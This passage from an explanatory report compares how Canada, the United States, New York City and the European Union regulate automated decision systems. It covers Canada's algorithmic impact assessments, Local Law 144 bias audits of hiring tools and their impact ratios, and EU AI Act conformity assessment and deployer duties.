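Under a more troubling instruction, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This earns the department fewer points on a mitigation question, but on a risk question it makes the system look safer. South Wales Police lost its equality argument through similar ignorance, which in Canada could put a department's system at a lower impact level.

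The directive also requires departments to have processes to test data and models for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards, and to publish information on how effective the system is. But it sets no maximum error rate or limit on differences between groups, so an official checking compliance has no figure to compare the results with.

Canada's employment department uses a model to find Employment Insurance files where a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model give it a risk score of 30 and place it at Level I, a low impact level. Its mitigation score of 29 was too low to reduce the risk score on either the current scale or the earlier one, which had 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. Officers do the recalculation if a client asks about a file. But Level I requires no notice, so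 a client whose file the model has wrongly set aside may have no reason to ask.

### How many assessments exist

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Reevely found in October 2021 that only two tools had been through the assessment, two and a half years after the directive took effect. The law professor Teresa Scassa told him that the internal review had examined the text of the directive but not how it had worked or whether anyone was using it.

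The next official count of published assessments was five, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, which Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat wrote for the 2022–23 review. They offered several explanations for the low number: the directive left out older systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the rule. By 2024 the total had reached 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In August 2024, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department.

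In 2025 a Treasury Board official told reporters that the Canadian government had no "full and complete list" of its AI, Global News reported, so nobody could say how many algorithmic impact assessments there should have been. The government published its first register that November, listing more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production and another 44% were in development.

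The counts of 18 assessments and 160 working systems do not show that departments ignored the rule about nine times in ten, because they are more than a year apart and not every system needs an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the duty to systems that make or support administrative decisions. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, and many of these search documents or draft text. Only 21% used personal information. But the register covers 42 of more than 200 federal organisations, so it probably misses some systems that do need an assessment.

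The compliance rate is therefore unknown, which is a serious weakness in a process standard. An inspector can tell whether a published assessment is complete, but can't find the missing ones without a list of systems. Scassa, who welcomed the register in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested linking each entry to its assessment. She noted that assessments are meant to be posted on the government's open data portal "and some are". A second version of the register was due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" in June.

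Enforcement has been mild. The directive allows any sanction available under federal financial law, and the consequences in the government's compliance framework range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone. They also found that the directive did not define a "meaningful explanation", did not require departments to publish anything about their peer reviews, and was unclear about when departments had to publish an assessment. The 2023 amendments dealt with the last two problems by requiring departments to publish both the peer review and the assessment before launch.

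The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed several compliance measures. A senior official would approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive, and the Secretariat would publish a digest every year. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct faults. This last proposal would do most to connect the paperwork with what happens to people. If officers overturn a third of a system's recommendations, for example, the override records give the department evidence that a questionnaire could not.

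Some of these changes have taken effect, since the current tool includes instructions for departments to approve their assessments as well as update them. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

### The United States and the order to stop

The US government also began with a questionnaire. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes one intended to help federal agencies "begin to assess risk" in automated decision systems. The Biden administration introduced binding rules in March 2024. The Trump administration issued the current, shorter rules on 3 April 2025 as White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

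The memorandum has no scoring system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Canada's test is wider because it can cover a system that only assists an official. A US agency whose staff treat a system's output as one consideration among several could argue that the system is not high-impact.

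For high-impact AI, an agency has to:

- test the system before use, under conditions that reflect the expected real-world results;
- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, have someone independent review it, and have an official accept the remaining risk;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects after launch;
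- train its operators, keep people able to intervene, offer those affected a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

If the supplier withholds the model, the agency has to test it another way, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers, rather than rely on the supplier's assurances alone as South Wales Police did.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. If a system does not comply and has no waiver, the agency has to stop using it. Canada's directive has no equivalent general requirement to stop using noncompliant systems, although a system at Level III or IV cannot start without approval.

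Agencies had until 3 April 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document that they were following the required practices and be ready to show OMB the evidence. The memorandum does not require them to publish the tests or the assessments, so outsiders have to rely on the agencies' yearly inventories of AI uses and the waiver summaries. Neither would prove that a system complies when an agency says it does.

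The US rules require more evidence about the system and impose a harsher consequence for failure, while the Canadian rules let the public read the assessment.

### Early thought, public records and paperwork

Supporters of impact assessments hope that officials will consider harm while a design is still easy to change. A little evidence suggests that writing an assessment changes how people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing forms, including the Canadian one, for an imagined generative AI system. Some changed their views of the system's risks and of how responsible AI experts were for addressing them. The students had no budget or launch date to worry about, so the result is weak evidence of how a department that has already signed a contract would respond. Canadian officials who run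 the scheme told the World Privacy Forum that teams with mixed expertise write better assessments, which is plausible but not an independent view.

The second benefit is the public record. Anyone can read the Employment Insurance assessment and notice that claimants may not know they should ask for a recalculation, and a researcher can compare dozens of such documents. Das and colleagues are less hopeful about the register, having found that its entries seldom explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what happens when it is wrong. They describe the result as "visibility without contestability". The 2024 review also proposed ending the duty to release custom source code, on the ground that no other government code carries such a duty.

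*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by Selbst, who had helped start the idea, gives the fullest account of how these assessments can go wrong. The paper is mainly about private companies, which Colorado planned to cover before it repealed its assessment duty. Selbst argues that only the company that builds a system knows enough to assess it, so any such law has to leave the company considerable discretion. The duty then passes to the company's lawyers and managers, whose work is to avoid liability and protect profit. They will tend to treat the assessment as a document to produce and leave out findings that a claimant could use. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who showed how employers responded to civil rights law with policies and grievance offices that courts then accepted as signs of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

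This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Selbst concludes that assessments will struggle, at least in the short term, to make companies change their designs. He still favours them because they also give policymakers information, which does not require full compliance. Even a defensive document shows which harms a company considered and which tests it ran.

Canadian departments have launch dates to meet, though no profits to protect, and a department that scores 62 mitigation points can avoid a requirement for human decisions. If departments tailor their answers to the scoring, their mitigation scores should cluster just above that threshold. Researchers could check this because the scores are in the published documents. However, the early record suggests that some departments do not write assessments at all. Selbst's argument does not address this problem, which deprives policymakers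 of what they could learn from even a poor assessment.

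## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to measure what their hiring software has done to applicants and to publish the figures. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, mostly records what a department plans to do with its system. The New York law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after twice revising its draft rules.

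### Which tools it covers and what employers must do

The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software built with machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. It also covers tools that only screen applicants at an early stage. It does not cover spreadsheets, junk email filters or software that only transcribes interviews.

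The department's rules narrow the phrase "substantially assist". An employer has to comply only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law covers the CV program because it rejects low scorers before anyone reads their applications. The same program would fall outside the law if a recruiter read every CV and gave the score the same weight as work experience. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool and do not have to report that decision.

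An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool.

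The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its website is enough. The statute requires the notice to let candidates request a different selection process, but under the department's rules the employer does not have to provide one. A candidate who objects to the tool can therefore only choose not to apply, unless another law, such as disability law, entitles her to an accommodation.

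The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so the maximum penalty for a full year is just under $550,000.

### A ratio with no minimum

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, $s_g$, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

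$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

The figure of 0.8 matters in American employment law because of the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test in a disparate impact suit. The tool in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.8, which just meets the threshold. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78,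 which is below the threshold.

Local Law 144 does not require hiring tools to meet the four-fifths rule or any other minimum ratio between groups' results. The department's rules include an example audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". For a scoring tool, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example, white applicants score above the median 58% as often as Hispanic applicants, and Asian women do so a third as often as Hispanic men. The audit is still valid, and the employer may keep using the tool once it has posted the figures.

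Local Law 144 is therefore a process standard that requires measuring an outcome. It would become a performance standard if it set a minimum impact ratio. A bad result has consequences only under other laws. Candidates can still sue for discrimination, and a published ratio of 0.33 would be useful evidence for them.

According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Illinois does not require an audit as New York City does, but since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 also omits the audit and focuses on written notice, but it allows courts to consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

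The audit compares only sexes, races and ethnic groups, so it would not show that the CV program rejects people who have been ill. The ratio also doesn't measure errors. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group, even though it would reject good applicants at the same rate as bad ones.

### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for the new documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of these employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

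The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

The figures do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no report on its website may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that it keeps private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Canada had a similar problem until it published a register of government systems. New York has no public register of tools or audits.

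Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers asked them directly, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Kaminski thinks risk regulation neglects this option of not using a technology. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because nobody audits the recruiters who do the work instead.

The 18 reports included duplicates, and the 13 distinct ones contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine (about 2%) were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share at or above 0.8 as 96%, but its own count makes it nearly 98%.) There is reason to doubt that such good results are typical. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

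That choice can make financial sense. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the EEOC and to any rejected applicant with a lawyer. Not publishing risks a fine, but the department first has to establish that the employer uses a covered tool. Local Law 144 does not protect firms that disclose poor results from discrimination claims, so the firms with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish. Similarly, Snap's own "high" rating became one of the ICO's reasons for investigating it.

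Publication was supposed to help job seekers choose where to apply. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and they often ran out of time. Some employers put the documents in a website footer or among unrelated legal notices. One published an audit report with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

### What the published audits contain

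*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the audits themselves. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

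In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2% that Wright and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of complete audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

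Some of these low ratios mean little because the groups are so small. In another of the department's example audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this problem but tends to remove Indigenous applicants from the results.

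Gerchick and colleagues found a larger problem with missing demographic data. Many people do not state their sex or race when they apply. The auditor must report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the ratios. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for a large majority of applicants in a few.

The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, $k$ the number of those whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants who could belong to any group. If all $x$ belong to this one, its true selection rate lies between two bounds:

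$$\frac{k}{n+x} \;\le\; s_g \;\le\; \frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

If the earlier example also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 were women, the tool would have selected 40 of 120 women if it rejected them all and 60 of 120 if it selected them all. The table also shows the milder assumption that the unknown applicants divide between the sexes as the known ones do. Both calculations keep the men's rate at 0.5.

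| The 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Half women | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.73 to 0.91 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the audits that disclosed how much demographic data was missing. If all the applicants whose demographics were unknown could belong to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants were divided in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% could have been. The researchers think the first assumption is unlikely. The second is more realistic, but it still leaves unclear whether more than a quarter of the ratios are above or below 0.8.

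Missing demographic data can change the impact ratios of small groups the most. The department's sample audit, which includes 17 Native American women, has 2,571 applicants whose sex is known and 250 who are unclassified. If the tool rejected all 250 and they were all women, the women's ratio would fall only from 0.98 to 0.81. If they were all Black men instead, the ratio for Black men could fall from 0.81 to 0.38.

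Auditors could narrow these ranges with little extra work by reporting how many of the unclassified applicants the tool selected. If it selected 8 of the 20 in the example, the women's ratio would have to be between 0.71 and 0.89. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to report that number, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so.

### Whose data, and which cut-off

Even a complete set of ratios may not describe the employer's own hiring. An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of what the tool did with real applicants, but these can come from several employers that bought the same tool. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling helps when one employer has too few applicants in each group for a meaningful test. But readers usually could not tell how much of the data came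 from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain some of the same results.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide discrimination, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each apply for finance jobs. The tool selects 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse, and 20 Black and 40 white applicants for finance. Across both jobs it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. In finance alone, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

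*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found this pattern in one vendor's records. The study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool's results for their group failed the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced those groups at the rate of the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward. Averages across all positions concealed these disparities, so the paper argues that auditors should analyse each position separately.

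Where there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data instead, as about 16% of the reports did. The rules require the summary to explain how the auditor obtained the test data but set no standard for its quality. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group whatever the real tool does, so the audit could not have found bias. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

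The formula for scoring tools can miss disparities because it compares how often each group scores above the median, while employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 might find 15 men and 5 women among them, for a ratio of 0.33. The published audit would be accurate, but a woman applying for the job would learn almost nothing from it about her chances.

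Some auditors misapplied the formula. An impact ratio compares a group with the most selected group, so it cannot be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The auditors had compared groups with something else, which makes every ratio too high. The law sets no pass mark, but one auditor said that tools had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants.

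An audit of the tool alone also leaves out the rest of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined hiring through a public employment agency in Barcelona, from the wording of vacancies to employers' final choices, and found five disparities that did not appear in the overall rates for men and women. They arose from how staff's keyword choices, the platform's filters and manual shortlisting worked together. The study concludes that an audit with the scope of Local Law 144 would have cleared the system.

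### Complaints and inspections

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results. Both work for a consultancy that carries out such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but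 DLA Piper gives the same figures.

The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore did not inspect any employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The department would learn of such employers mainly through complaints, and it received very few. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. This is partly because complaints were misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because a candidate who never received a notice has no way of knowing that the employer owed her one, and the students' experience suggests that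 many candidates would miss a notice that did exist.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. This is weak reassurance, because the department had found one problem where the auditors found 17. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, more technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. Renewal needs checking because Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. But the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

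The department's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. In August 2026, however, Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet. The city has also not changed what private employers must measure or publish. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees.

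## Conformity assessment and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires its main check before a provider can sell a tool, whereas New York's auditors measure what a hiring tool has already done to applicants. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the EU check itself. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most extensive duties cover "high-risk" AI systems and will not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, so they have no enforcement record yet.

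The Act's method comes from EU product safety law. A lift manufacturer, for example, must show through a conformity assessment that its lifts meet the legal requirements, sign a declaration that they do, and attach the CE marking. It can then sell the lifts anywhere in the EU. The Act extends conformity assessment to software that makes or shapes decisions about people, where the harm is more often an unfair decision than an injury.

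### Is the CV program high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs outside certification under other EU laws, such as a medical device, or because it is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entry includes software that analyses and filters job applications, so the CV program starts out as high-risk.

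A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts every CV into the same format would probably qualify, but the CV-screening program would not, because it decides whom to reject. The screening program also profiles people, and a listed system that does so is always high-risk, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Classification also depends on the provider's intended use, so an employer could not change the program's status by having a recruiter read every CV, although it can in New York.

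Providers classify their own systems. If a provider decides that a listed system is not high-risk, it has to write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this registration, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and Council kept it and shortened the entry. The shorter entry, which is still more than New York requires, names the exception that the provider relies on but no longer summarises the provider's grounds. Authorities can still request those grounds.

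### What the provider has to write and test

The provider of the CV program must run a risk management process for as long as the program is in use. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, adopts measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also train and test the program on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine those data for bias. A careful provider would find at this stage that the program marks down employment gaps and that some of them come from illness.

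The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. The provider must choose metrics and thresholds in advance, test the system against them, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

An overall error rate can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the provider commits to wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of qualified applicants, and tests the program on 2,000 qualified people, 40 of whom had a long illness. The program rejects all 40 and 50 of the other 1,960, so it passes with an error rate of 4.5%. The technical documentation must also give the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This would reveal the problem if the provider treated people with gaps in their CVs as a group, but the Act doesn't require it to.

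The technical documentation covers the system's design, data, test results, risk management, arrangements for human supervision and plan for monitoring after sale. The provider keeps this documentation for ten years. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as testing, data handling, incident reports and staff responsibilities.

### Who checks the file

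Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance with the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for every use in Annex III except biometrics, such as facial recognition. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the program does too, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the program.

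Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider can choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied official technical standards. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a much more thorough procedure than internal control.

| | Internal control | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
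| Who examines the documentation | The provider | A notified body |
| Access to data and model | The provider's own | Full access to the data where relevant, and to the model as a last resort |
| Tests | The provider's own | The notified body can demand more, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| After the sale | No outside audit | Periodic audits of the quality management system |
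| Who can refuse approval | Only the provider | The notified body |

Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* why the later audits matter. An AI system can deteriorate in use, and its workings are often too opaque for a single inspection to reveal much. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and only repeated visits can show whether it follows its own procedures. Internal control, by contrast, includes one check of the quality management system and no later surveillance. Jacobs, Kuch and their colleagues all work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets assessors, though they write in a personal capacity. They may be inclined to favour outside assessment, but their reading of the two procedures is correct.

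Outside assessment has its own weakness, because notified bodies are often private companies hired by the providers they assess. New York's bias auditors are in much the same position.

A provider that substantially modifies the CV program has to repeat the assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a program that keeps learning from new applications can change within those limits without a new assessment.

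### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act uses terms like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" without specifying how many CVs a provider must test or how to count errors. Harmonised standards should supply that detail. The EU's official standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities must presume that its program meets every requirement the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats this presumption of conformity as a central part of the system. A provider may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

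The presumption of conformity makes the content of the standards as important as the Act itself. If the standard on accuracy sets a limit on wrongful rejections, hiring tools will in effect have to meet a performance standard. If it only requires providers to choose a measure and record the result, the duty remains a process standard, and a provider with poor results could still benefit from the presumption.

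High-risk duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The Commission must also request standards that cover the AI Act and the older product laws together. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this should let a company follow one set of standards instead of two.

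### The employer's duties

An employer that buys the CV program is a deployer, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives it a shorter list of duties. It must:

- use the program according to the provider's instructions;
- assign supervision to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
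- monitor the program, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, and tell workers and their representatives if the system will apply to staff.

Most of these duties depend on the provider's instructions. An employer told to review a sample of rejected CVs every month may notice that people with employment gaps keep failing, but if the instructions do not mention gaps, the employer can monitor exactly as instructed and miss the problem. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short, so an applicant who first suspects the program a year after her rejection may find that the employer has deleted the record of her score.

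If the employer has reason to think that the program, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the program and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. This duty arises from a result in use, so careful preparation does not excuse the employer from it. But the employer has to notice the problem first, which is difficult with wrongful rejections.

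An employer that uses a general chatbot to score job applications can also become a provider without meaning to. Because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, including the conformity assessment, even though it knows nothing about how the system was trained. Since July 2026 the Act has set out the help the original provider must give, including documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a line in the terms of use may leave the employer with the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

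### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also write an assessment of a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV program must therefore write this assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys it need not. Both must carry out a DPIA under data protection law.

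The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The last part improves on the DPIA, which need not say what happens after a failure. But Article 27 does not require the council to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, as a DPIA does, so the council could complete the assessment without asking whether it needs the program at all. The council may also rely on an earlier assessment by the provider, which would then have judged the risks of its own product.

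Under Article 27, the deployer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. It does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database with a summary of the findings, so outsiders can read more of their assessments than of most data protection impact assessments. The Act's list of fines for providers and deployers omits Article 27, so national legislatures decide the penalty for skipping the assessment.

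*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum, which national authorities can exceed with stricter scrutiny before a system goes into use, while the provider's duties are uniform across the EU and exist mainly to let products circulate freely. On this reading, a country could require its councils to publish the whole impact assessment, but could not require an outside assessor for the CV program. The range of rights to be assessed is also open to dispute. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others too.

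### When the program harms someone

Results matter more once the program is on sale. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the program performs in use by customers, and to check that it still meets the Act. These data could reveal patterns that no single employer can detect. If one company rejects ten applicants with career gaps due to illness, that may look like chance, but 500 such rejections across fifty companies would not look like chance.

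Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, and less time if someone has died. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

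A discriminatory rejection is harder to recognise as an incident than a death is. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination against disabled people at work, and a long illness can amount to a disability, so the CV program's treatment of employment gaps might well be reportable. Someone would first have to notice the pattern, connect it to illness and conclude that it broke the law. The provider initially makes that judgement and has little reason to make it quickly.

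Market surveillance authorities' main powers closely fit the distinction between process and outcome. Under *Article 83*, a missing CE mark, declaration, registration or technical file is a breach in itself, whether or not the system has harmed anyone. Under *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order the operator to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

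The third power, in *Article 82* of the Act, covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If the authority finds such a system, it must require the operator to remove the risk within a set time. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. The other member states learn of the finding at once, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. A provider of the CV program could therefore have to change it even after following every standard and documenting every test.

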